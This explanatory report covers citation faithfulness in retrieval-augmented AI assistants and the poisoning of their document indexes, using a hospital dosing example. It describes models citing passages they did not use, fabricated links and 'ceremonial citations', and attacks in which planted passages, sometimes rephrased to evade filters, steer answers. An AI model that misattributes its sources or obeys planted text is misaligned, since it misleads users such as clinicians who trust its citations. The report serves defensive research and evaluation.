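Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. The causal effect is hard to observe directly, but researchers can test its consequences. For example, adding irrelevant text to the retrieved documents shouldn't change the citations if the answer stays the same.

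The researchers tested this on Command R+, a model that the AI company Cohere trained to answer from documents. They gave it real Google questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. After it answered, they added a short phrase from the answer to a passage that the model hadn't cited for that phrase, and asked the question again.

In one test, the researchers asked the model who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The model correctly answered Carl Weathers and cited two passages. When the researchers added his name to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model cited that passage too.

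| Where the researchers added the phrase | Cases in which the model repeated the phrase | Cases in which it cited the altered passage |
|---|---|---|
| A passage from an unrelated question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| A passage that the model had judged relevant but not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| A passage that the model had cited for something else | 525 | 290 (55%) |

Wallat and colleagues summarise their result as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations. The 57% is how often the model cited a passage that the researchers had altered to attract a citation, so the share of its ordinary citations that are unfaithful could be much lower.

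The altered passages might also have given the model enough information to answer, in which case citing them could have been faithful. The published version, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), checked this by giving the model only the altered passage. The model produced the original phrase in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with at least 30% when it had passages it had originally cited. Most of the altered passages therefore probably didn't contain the answer, although the low rate for the original passages suggests that the model's wording also varied a lot between runs.

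### The 2026 reproduction

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. They asked the model for exactly one citation per sentence, so citing the altered passage meant dropping the original citation.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of its answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

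The control measures how often the model would have cited the same passage without the added words. Subtracting this gives the effect of the words themselves:

effect = P(cites the passage with the words) − P(cites the passage without them)

In the main test, the researchers added words to a passage that the model hadn't cited. On Natural Questions, the model then cited the altered passage instead for 52 of 371 statements. Without the added words, it cited that passage for none of the 371, so the effect was 14.0 percentage points.

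The control made a bigger difference for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. If a citation anywhere in the answer counted, the model cited 58 of 69 altered passages on Natural Questions, or 84%. The model had cited all 69 before the change, so the effect was −16 points and the 84% is not evidence of widespread post-rationalisation. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the sentence they had copied from, the effect was +13 points.

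This doesn't overturn the 55% that Wallat and colleagues found for similar passages, because they also looked for a citation attached to the original phrase. One reason for their higher rates may be that Command R+ could cite several passages for one phrase, so it could add the altered passage without dropping a good one.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model. The training rewarded them mainly for correct answers, so it might have taught them to pay more attention to their sources. The table shows how often each model cited the altered passage in the main test.

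| Question set | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| RAGTruth (other web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The original model's rate was about one in seven on only two of the three Wikipedia sets. It was about one in 11 on QAMPARI and about one in 34 on RAGTruth, so an organisation can't assume that any of these rates applies to its own files.

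None of the agents was measurably more faithful than the original model, and R-Search was 3 points worse on RAGTruth. A moderate improvement is still possible in some cases. For Search-R1 on Natural Questions, the data are consistent with a fall of up to 6.9 points in the rate of unfaithfulness, which would halve it. But there is little reason to expect an improvement, because the training gave an agent full credit for a correct answer even if it cited the wrong passage. Khan and Bhuyan suggest penalising agents during training when their citations follow the added words.

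Every agent in the test also received the same five passages and couldn't search. The agents chose their own documents in training, and they might cite differently when they can do that.

Some of the switches may also have a more innocent explanation. The prompt restricted the models to answering from the passages, and the altered passage contained words from the answer, so a model that cited it may have been following instructions very literally. Khan and Bhuyan didn't check by hand how often this explanation fits.

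### How one model decides to cite

Another way to study faithfulness is to look inside the model. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) examines Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The researchers ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. The model usually added a citation only when the document contained the answer.

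They then copied the activity of one part of the model from one run into the other, to see whether it changed the model's preference for starting a citation over ending the sentence. They scored each part as

score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

where each term is the strength of the preference in that run. If the preference is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one, and copying one part into the irrelevant run raises it to 1, the score is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5. That part restores half of the difference.

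One of the strongest signals was a name that appeared in both the document and the question. When the document said that Kampala is the capital of Uganda and the question asked for the capital of Uganda, the model internally marked "Uganda" as a match. Copying this signal was enough to restore or break the citation. If the citation depended on using the document, the researchers expected the model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", to have more influence than it did.

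The researchers could also change how often the model cited sources without changing its answers much. Strengthening the relevant parts of the model by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. Weakening some of those parts removed 9 of 13 citations that shouldn't have been there.

This suggests that citing and answering are partly separate processes. If so, a model could cite a supplier's leaflet because it mentions tolvarine, even if the dose in its answer came from somewhere else. But van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap. They studied one small model, mainly with one document at a time, and larger models may cite differently.

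### When it matters whether the model used the source

If the source supports the statement, a reader may not need to know whether the model used it. A pharmacist who finds the model's 20 mg figure in the cited formulary has checked the dose. People also add citations afterwards, as when a doctor who already knows a dose looks up a reference for it.

Whether a model reads a document or relies on memory matters more when the document changes. Suppose a committee cuts a drug's dose limit in its formulary from 20 mg to 10 mg. A model that reads the formulary will give the new limit, but a model that relies on memory may still answer 20 mg while citing the new entry. An administrator who tested the citations before the change would have found no difference between the two models.

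Faithful citations also help administrators find the cause of a mistake. If the assistant gives a wrong dose and cites a leaflet, the administrator will probably delete the leaflet. This won't help if the dose came from the model's training or another document.

A direct test of whether the model used a cited passage is to remove the passage and see whether the answer changes. *Cited but Unused*, a November 2026 paper, describes several methods based on this idea. But an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the passage. If two passages give the same 20 mg limit, the model can use the second when the first is gone.

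### Audits of medical and news answers

Audits of commercial products mostly measure whether sources exist and support the answers, because outsiders can't see inside the models. An early audit by Liu, Zhang and Liang in 2023 found that four search engines with AI answers had citation precision of about 75% and recall of about 52%.

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SourceCheckup, a tool that splits medical answers into statements and uses a language model to check them against the cited sources. The researchers applied it to seven models, using 800 medical questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources.

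Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers contained at least one statement that the sources didn't fully support. GPT-4o with web search did best, but about 30% of its statements lacked support and nearly half of its answers weren't fully supported.

Those two figures suggest that unsupported statements cluster in certain answers. If each answer had ten statements, and each statement had an independent 70% chance of being supported, only about 3% of answers would be fully supported. About half were, so some of the others must have had many unsupported statements. A reader who finds one bad citation therefore has good reason to check the rest.

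The checker can also make mistakes. In an earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), GPT-4 agreed with doctors 88% of the time on whether a source was relevant. If the final checker misjudged 12% of supported statements and 12% of unsupported ones, a measured rate of 30% unsupported statements would correspond to a true rate of about 24%, which would still be high for medical advice.

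The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to study how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions in 14 languages in May and June 2025, and judged 2,709 answers.

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports significant problems with sources in 31% of answers, including missing sources and sources that didn't support the answer. Gemini had such problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Only 20% of answers overall had significant accuracy problems, so some answers with poor sources must still have been broadly accurate.

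Gemini often attributed information to a broadcaster without linking to it. In one answer, it repeatedly credited its explanation of the Los Angeles fires to CBC News, but none of its five links went to CBC. The journalists began each question with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which may have led Gemini to name the broadcaster. Ordinary users rarely make such requests, so the 72% could be too high for everyday use.

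The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that make an answer look well researched but don't support it. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all gave links with plausible addresses to pages that had never existed, sometimes on a broadcaster's own site. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that such links might make readers think it had quietly removed articles on controversial subjects.

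The journalists could have been stricter because they were judging how competitors for their audience used their work. The free version of Copilot is also a different product from Microsoft 365 Copilot. The study is good evidence that sourcing problems were common across languages in 2025, but it doesn't give an error rate for workplace assistants.

### Deep research agents in 2026

Deep research agents search many web pages and write long reports with citations. Their links now usually work, which can make the reports look more reliable than they are. For the strongest models in *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to relevant pages. But only 39% to 77% of citations were factually accurate when checked against the page. A reader who checked only that a link opened a page on the right subject would miss many of the errors.

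*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) concentrates on whether the pages exist, and estimates that 3% to 13% of cited addresses are fabricated. It also points out that audits of support can overlook this problem. Suppose 10% of an agent's links are fabricated and a checker simply skips them. If the checker finds that 80% of the remaining citations have support, the true share is

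0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, or 72%

The same paper mentions an earlier benchmark that found support for 78% of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% from Claude with search. Both figures are higher than the later audit's 39% to 77%, but the two audits used different tasks and methods, so the difference doesn't show that citations got worse.

Some apparent errors may also come from changes to the cited pages. An auditor who opens a link after the page has been edited may not find a statement that was there when the agent read it. This matters most for news and for assistants that use stored copies of the web.

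Deep research systems often use several agents to search and summarise, and another, the orchestrator, to coordinate them. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced errors through three open systems. The system with a smaller model hallucinated at every stage. In the two with stronger models, the main problem shifted from hallucination in other agents to citation errors in the orchestrator. Stronger models may therefore make up fewer facts but still attribute some true ones to the wrong source.

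### Good citations to bad documents

A citation that passes every test can still support a dangerous answer. The table compares four answers the assistant might give to the tolvarine question when the hospital's limit is 20 mg.

| What happened | Link works | Source supports the dose | Model used the source | Right dose for this hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model read the formulary and answered 20 mg | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
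| The model remembered 20 mg and cited the formulary | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The model read the April copy of the regulator's page and answered 40 mg | Yes | The stored copy does, but the live page doesn't | Yes | No |
| The model read a planted leaflet and answered 80 mg | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The citation to the planted leaflet fully meets the definitions of precision, recall and faithfulness, while the citation that fails the faithfulness test accompanies a correct dose. An attacker needs faithfulness, because a false leaflet can't change the answer of a model that doesn't use it. Training models to follow their documents more closely could therefore make both citations more informative and poisoning more effective.

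A support check that uses the April copy will accept the citation, but one that opens the live page will reject it. Similarly, an organisation that checks citations against its own index may accept a citation to a policy it has revoked if the policy is still in the index.

Real assistants also cite sources that readers have good reason to distrust. In the EBU study, ChatGPT and Copilot both cited a Czech website that the Czech army's secret service had identified as spreading Russian disinformation. Yle's journalists complained that assistants presented social media posts and personal blogs alongside established news organisations without indicating that they differed in reliability.

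In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat on 100 claims about subjects that attract misinformation. They checked whether the cited source supported each part of an answer and, separately, whether that source was credible. An answer that accurately repeats a conspiracy website would score well for support but badly for credibility. Of the four assistants, Perplexity cited the most credible sources.

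*When fluency outpaces provenance* argues that in medicine, someone also has to ask whether a source is adequate for the user's situation. That depends on its date, the kind of study, the patients it covers and the institution behind it. For the tolvarine question, the pharmacist would need to know who wrote the leaflet, whether the pharmacy committee approved it and whether a newer version exists. Comparing the answer with the leaflet cannot provide this information.

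### How often readers check

There seems to be no published measurement of how often people open the citations in a workplace assistant. The closest evidence is from interviews with primary care doctors in the United States and the Netherlands, reported in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*. Some doctors said they checked the references, and one chose Perplexity because it shows its sources. Others relied on their own knowledge, reread the answer or asked the model further questions. The interviews don't establish how many doctors check references or how often.

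Surveys suggest that many people may see little need to check AI answers. In BBC research cited in the EBU report, just over a third of UK adults, and nearly half of those under 35, completely trusted AI summaries to be accurate. The trust people report in a survey may differ from how they act when an answer affects a patient.

Citations might discourage checking by making an answer look more reliable. Van Dort and Heuss cite research in which even misleading explanations increased people's trust in AI. But that research concerned explanations in general, and Wallat and colleagues caution that the effect of misleading citations on trust still needs testing.

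Checking only some citations may miss one that doesn't support its statement. In the earlier example, a pharmacist who opened one of the five citations at random would have a 20% chance of finding the bad one. Opening all five still wouldn't draw attention to the claim about ibuprofen, because it has no citation.

Long lists of links make checking harder. Perplexity listed 19 links when NRK asked it how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, but its answer referred to only three of them. Paywalls prevent some checks, and links to a site's front page leave the reader to search for the right article.

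Microsoft also shows readers Copilot's Bing queries in the chat, but not in the Word or PowerPoint pane. If the query was "tolvarine maximum dose", without the word "kidney", the pharmacist could see that the answer might be for patients with healthy kidneys.

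## Controls on sources and what they cost

Citations can't keep bad documents out of an answer, so the organisation has to control which documents the assistant uses. It can act before indexing a document, at retrieval, while the model writes its answer, or after someone reports a mistake.

Research on defences has mostly focused on the later stages. Xu and colleagues classified 64 papers on attacks and 56 on defences. In 42 of the attack papers, the attacker starts by changing the corpus, but only four of the defence papers focus mainly on protecting the corpus or tracing errors back to it.

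### Before a document enters the index

| Control | What it stops | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of approved sources | Documents from anyone not on the list | Mistakes and planted text in an approved source | Useful documents may be left out |
| Write permissions | Outsiders, and most staff, editing official documents | An attacker using an authorised account | Corrections have to wait for an authorised person |
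| Signed documents | Forged documents and changes made after signing | False statements that the signer approved | Managing keys, and suppliers who don't sign |
| Review of new material | False statements that the reviewer recognises | Small, plausible changes | Staff time and delay |

A digital signature shows that a document came from the holder of a particular key and hasn't changed since. If the pharmacy committee signs each formulary entry, the indexing software can reject an altered copy. But it would still accept an entry if a clerk typed 200 mg instead of 20 mg before the committee signed it. Xu and colleagues describe a system, Proof-Carrying Answers, that extends this kind of check from the stored evidence to the finished answer.

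Review can catch the clerk's mistake, but it takes a lot of staff time. If a hospital adds 300 documents a day and each takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes 25 hours a day, which is more than three full-time reviewers can do. If only six of those documents could affect a dose, checking those six takes half an hour. It makes sense to review documents according to the harm they could do, and to keep unreviewed ones out of the index used to answer dosing questions.

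Review also delays correct information. A committee that takes three days to approve documents will hold up an urgent safety notice for three days unless there is a faster route. That route needs its own checks, because an attacker could label a false notice urgent.

### Limits on what the assistant can search

An organisation can keep a separate index for each level of trust. For the tolvarine question, the assistant could search the formulary first and search suppliers' leaflets only if the formulary had no entry. A planted leaflet then couldn't outrank the formulary, however closely it matched the question. This doesn't help if the formulary is wrong, or if the software fails to recognise a dosing question and searches the general index.

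Domain allow-lists limit web retrieval to approved sites. They improved the answers in Masanneck and colleagues' neurology test, but the researchers knew which sites had the answers. A list needs maintenance, and an approved site may still publish text from people the organisation doesn't trust. For example, allowing a medical society's whole domain may also allow its discussion forum.

Microsoft's rule for sensitive prompts controls what leaves the organisation. An administrator chooses types of data, and Copilot doesn't search the web when a prompt contains them. This works best for data with a recognisable format, such as a credit card number. A rare diagnosis combined with a ward name could identify a patient without matching any format. A rule applied only to the prompt would also miss names that Copilot itself adds to the Bing query. If the rule is too broad, staff lose web results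 for harmless questions. The rule also doesn't keep out false web pages, because a prompt with no sensitive data can still retrieve one.

### Filtering the retrieved passages

TRIS, the defence by Bin Munir and colleagues, filters 50 retrieved passages before they reach the model. It groups them with a second embedding model, keeps the largest group, and discards any passage whose opening words nearly repeat the question, a common feature of planted passages. An optional check has a language model answer the question without the passages, then removes those that strongly contradict its answer, unless there is evidence of a genuine update.

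The researchers planted five passages for each of 100 questions per benchmark. On Natural Questions, the standard version of TRIS cut the attack's success rate from 67% to 3%. The attack had lowered the share of correct answers from 76% to 33%, and TRIS brought it back to 74%. On HotpotQA, TRIS cut the attack's success rate from 87% to 14%, but only 58% of answers were correct, compared with 74% before the attack.

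The check for repeated questions provided most of the protection, cutting attack success on Natural Questions to 4% by itself. Attackers can avoid it by rephrasing the question, and the retriever still found almost all of their passages when they did. TRIS let through 32% of these rephrased attacks without the consistency check and 15% with it. The consistency check added 16 to 19 seconds per question, while the other two took about 12 milliseconds. Bin Munir and colleagues didn't test attackers who also knew which embedding model TRIS used for grouping.

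The consistency check depends on what the model learned in training. It produced no judgement on any of ten questions about events after that training. It would probably also produce none about a hospital's private dose limit, so a rephrased false leaflet would only have to get past the grouping step.

How well other filters work may also depend on how researchers wrote the planted text. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) deleted the copied question from each passage published with PoisonedRAG. The retriever still found 93% of the passages, but the share that the RAGuard filter missed rose from 19% to 76%. At least eight of the 21 published defence evaluations they examined used passages containing the question.

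Twelve of the 21 evaluations didn't report how many genuine documents the filter discarded in the setting it used. This loss can be large. When Kumar and Sahaym ran the first stage of TrustRAG, another filter, it discarded 24% of genuine documents. At that rate, if only one passage gives the tolvarine limit, the pharmacist would lose it about one time in four, even with no attacker.

### Answering from each document separately

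RobustRAG, introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. One version keeps only the keywords that appear in enough of the answers. A single false passage can change only the answer drawn from it, so it can't make the model ignore the other passages.

RobustRAG makes it possible to prove a limit on the damage from false passages. On a set of questions about the news, it answered 71% correctly with no attack. For 38% of the questions, the proof guaranteed a correct answer whatever the attacker wrote, as long as the number of false passages stayed within a set limit. In tests with real attacks, the attack success rate fell from over 90% to about 10%.

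Later methods aim to lose less information or run faster. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also gets a separate answer from each document, then uses another model to check every pair of answers for contradictions. It keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, favouring higher-ranked documents in a tie, and the model answers from that set. If the contradiction test is perfect, this removes every false document when fewer than half are false. If the test is imperfect, the proof requires low error rates and at most a fifth of the documents to be false, and it shows only that success is highly likely when there are many documents.

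Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, avoid generating all those answers. They measure how each passage changes the internal state of a separate, smaller model:

δᵢ = hᵢ − h₀

Here h₀ is the state after the model reads the question alone, and hᵢ is the state after it reads the question with passage i. Subtracting the average change removes the effect of what all the passages share, such as their subject. RAGSentinel then discards passages that are far from the centre of the rest. It is guaranteed to remove every planted passage if planted passages are a minority and affect the model differently enough from genuine ones. The second condition is an assumption about the data, which the proof can't establish.

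Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, compare groups of passages. If the system retrieves K passages, of which ε are planted, and forms every possible group of n, most groups are free of planted text when

C(K − ε, n) > ½ × C(K, n)

where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n passages from K. With eight passages in groups of three there are 56 groups. One planted passage leaves 35 of them clean, which is a majority, but two leave only 20. In this setup, the guarantee therefore covers one planted passage. It limits how far the combined meaning of the selected passages can shift, which isn't the same as guaranteeing a correct answer.

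The table gives results for PoisonedRAG attacks on Natural Questions. Quan and colleagues tested both RobustRAG and RAGSentinel, using Llama 3.1 8B.

| Defence | Attack success, without and with defence | Correct answers with no attack, without and with defence | Correct answers under attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIS (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 67%, 3% | 76% without | 74% |
| RobustRAG (Llama 3.1 8B) | 38%, 6% | 78%, 67% | 68% |
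| RAGSentinel (Llama 3.1 8B) | 38%, 3% | 78%, 71% | 68% |
| PRA-RAG (Vicuna 7B) | 45%, 1% | 67%, 53% | 49% |

These defences stopped most attacks, but the last three also made the assistant less accurate when nobody was attacking it. PRA-RAG reduced accuracy by 14 percentage points with Vicuna, but by only one with Mistral 7B. An organisation accepts this loss of accuracy on every question, even though attacks may be rare.

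The defences also slow down responses. On Natural Questions, Quan and colleagues measured about 3 seconds per question for RobustRAG, 1 second for RAGSentinel and half a second for an undefended system.

How defences compare can depend on their settings. In Bin Munir and colleagues' main test, RobustRAG answered only 5% of HotpotQA questions correctly. When they tried other settings on 30 questions, it answered 67% correctly and let through 3% of attacks, which was better than TRIS on both measures.

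### When attackers know the defence

Xu and colleagues found that researchers rarely test defences against attackers who know how they work. In one such test, Quan and colleagues gave attackers full knowledge of RAGSentinel's method but no access to the smaller model it used, and the attack's success rate on HotpotQA rose only from 8% to 11%. By contrast, *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of defences, cites an attack that made document detectors miss up to about 96% of planted documents.

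Shen and colleagues tried to get a planted document past their own contradiction test. The document told the model to answer "A or B", where A was correct and B was false, because the test rarely treats "A or B" as contradicting "A". When the planted document ranked first, it got into the final set for 72% of questions, compared with 61% for an ordinary attack. Accuracy didn't fall, because the model often chose the correct answer when it saw both. But it is worrying that even an ordinary planted document usually got through if it ranked first.

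ReliabilityRAG gives more weight to high-ranking documents because it is hard to push a false page to the top of a web search. In an organisation's own index, however, planted documents often rank first. Shen and colleagues suggest that organisations use other signals, such as the author's seniority or the date of the last update. Seniority could help, but favouring recent documents would also favour newly planted ones.

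### When the majority is wrong

RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG, RAGSentinel and PRA-RAG all depend on most of the relevant passages being genuine. That assumption is reasonable when hundreds of web pages answer a question. But if only the formulary gives the hospital's tolvarine limit, one planted leaflet makes up half of the relevant passages.

The majority of documents can also be out of date. Suppose the index holds four old documents that give a 40 mg limit and one new notice that cuts it to 30 mg. A system that follows the majority would choose 40 mg and might discard the notice as suspicious. Genuine documents can disagree for good reasons, such as when a hospital sets a stricter limit than the regulator. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, a filter based on ReliabilityRAG's contradiction check discarded 42% of genuine documents.

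The system could respond to a disagreement by searching again. *ShieldRAG* (2026) rewrites the question around each candidate answer and looks for more evidence. For tolvarine, it might run one search for the 20 mg limit and another for the 80 mg limit. This could help if the hospital had other documents on the drug's dose limit, but would help little if the formulary entry was the only one.

Telling a model to be cautious about unreliable evidence can make it endorse false claims more often. Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested such an instruction in *Prevented is Not Protected*. With one planted passage per question, the share of answers that endorsed the false claim rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions, according to an automated judge.

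Dahal and Xiong also found that the usual measure, which counts answers containing the false claim, can hide a defence's benefits. On HotpotQA with one planted passage, 60 of 100 answers contained the claim with or without TrustRAG, but many of the defended answers mentioned it only to question or reject it. By the judge's count, TrustRAG reduced endorsements of the claim from 35 to 11. A hand check still found six questions on which the system endorsed a false claim with TrustRAG but not without it.

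Thornton cites a benchmark of 13 attacks and seven defences in which combined defences worked better than single ones but still left some risk. For example, if review catches 80% of false documents and a filter catches 90% of the rest, 2% get through. The true figure could be higher, because a carefully written document that fools the reviewer may also be harder for the filter to detect.

### Tracing a wrong answer and repairing the index

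If a pharmacist reports a wrong dose in an answer, the administrator has to find the document that caused the error. RAGForensics does this by having a language model examine the retrieved texts in several rounds and pick out those responsible. It can only be used after someone notices the wrong answer.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, present TRACE, which looks for the attacker's answer before the model replies. It measures how strongly each token xᵢ in a document pushes the model towards an opening such as "Yes, the answer is:":

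influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ₓᵢ log P(y | x)‖

where y is the opening and x is the text the model reads. A large value means that a small change to the token's embedding would make the opening much more or less likely. TRACE ignores punctuation, common words and words from the question, then looks for influential phrases that recur across documents. If five planted leaflets all say "80 mg", that phrase should stand out. TRACE then repeats the test using the phrase itself as y, and raises an alarm if influential words again recur.

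In a balanced setting, TRACE detected 88% of attacks and falsely flagged 13% of ordinary questions, averaged over three models. With two of those models, it took 1 to 1.3 seconds per question, compared with 5 to 9 seconds for RAGForensics. TRACE needs access to the model's internal calculations, so customers couldn't run it on a closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

A 13% false alarm rate is a serious problem if attacks are rare. Suppose staff ask 10,000 questions and ten of them retrieve planted documents. TRACE would catch about nine attacks and raise more than 1,300 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. For this reason, Chen and colleagues recommend it as a first check before closer investigation. The false alarm rate was 39% in a small test where at least three genuine documents supported the correct answer. TRACE may also miss a single planted document, because it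 looks for repetition. The researchers tested it on PoisonedRAG and didn't design an attack to evade it.

A simpler way to trace answers is to record which passages the model received for each question. At 10,000 questions a day, with six passages per question and 50 bytes for each passage's identifier and version, the log grows by 3 megabytes a day. An administrator can use it to find everyone who received an answer based on the false leaflet. If the log also stores the questions, it may contain patients' details and need protection.

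Once the administrator has found the leaflet, the quickest fix is to block its identifier at retrieval. They can then delete the original, clear any saved answers and rebuild the index. Before rebuilding, they should also search other documents, such as support tickets, for copies of the false claim. At an assumed 100 passages a second, rebuilding an index of a million passages takes almost three hours. Many systems would keep using the old index during that time, so the block has to come first. Asking the original question again in several wordings is an easy way to check whether the repair worked.

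### What guidance and law require

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition has entries on data and model poisoning and on vector and embedding weaknesses. OWASP recommends tracking where data came from, vetting suppliers, accepting documents only from verified sources, restricting access within vector databases and logging retrieval. These are sensible controls for the tolvarine index, but following them is voluntary.

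In May 2025, US security agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on securing the data used to train and operate AI systems. It recommends that organisations use reliable sources, record provenance, use digital signatures and check that data hasn't changed in storage or transit. The guidance is voluntary, and it covers how organisations handle data, not whether products should have web search on by default.

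Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure, with measures against attacks such as data poisoning where appropriate. The article describes data poisoning as manipulation of training data, which doesn't clearly include planting a false leaflet in a retrieval index. The leaflet better fits another category the article covers, inputs designed to make a model err. An ordinary office assistant usually isn't high-risk, but one intended to guide treatment could be if it counts as a medical device.

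As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties from August 2026 to high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying those dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A hospital should check the amended text before relying on the original dates.

The OWASP entries, the agencies' guidance and Article 15 don't set a default for web search. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer, because from December 2027 it requires products with digital elements to have a secure default configuration. But it doesn't specify which sources an assistant should search, and it covers cloud services only in part.

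### Four default policies for a hospital

The best argument for having web search on by default is that outdated information can also harm patients. A live search could find a safety warning before the formulary's next review, and staff won't benefit from search if they don't know it's available. This policy is strongest if the assistant searches only approved sites and shows web results separately from the formulary. Without those limits, staff start relying on pages that nobody at the hospital has assessed.

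Keeping search off by default gives a hospital time to set up allow-lists, logging and rules for sensitive data before anyone uses it. Staff are also more likely to notice missing web results than a bad source. However, some hospitals will leave search off through neglect, and their staff may paste questions into a public chatbot instead, where the hospital has even less control.

A forced choice at setup makes someone decide. The browser experiment by Allcott and colleagues supports this, since asking people to choose removed most of the effect of inattention. But those people were choosing a search engine for themselves and knew both options. A hospital administrator may not know how to compare a formulary with the open web, and might click whatever finishes the setup. If the vendor marks one option as recommended, many administrators will probably treat it as a default. The choice would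 be more useful if the screen showed who can write the sources, what data leaves the hospital and how old the copies may be.

Defaults that vary by role can match sources to the work. A communications officer needs the open web, a ward pharmacist needs the formulary and the regulator's site, and a researcher may need medical journals. This avoids giving everyone the settings that suit the most cautious or the most adventurous department. But roles are only a rough guide, because a pharmacist may also write newsletters. Someone also has to update the groups when people change jobs, and role-based defaults take more work to set up, which a small clinic may not have the staff time to do.

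For a hospital, combining the last two policies is probably the strongest option. The vendor would keep web search off until an administrator chose a setting for each role, and the system would search the formulary first for dosing questions. A small clinic could start with one cautious setting for everyone.

The hospital could test this choice by running its own past questions with web search on and off, then having pharmacists count how often search corrected a wrong answer and how often it made a right one wrong. If both kinds of change matter equally, search is worth having when the corrections outnumber the new mistakes. But a dangerous dose should count for more than a missing detail, so the pharmacists would also need to record how serious each change was.
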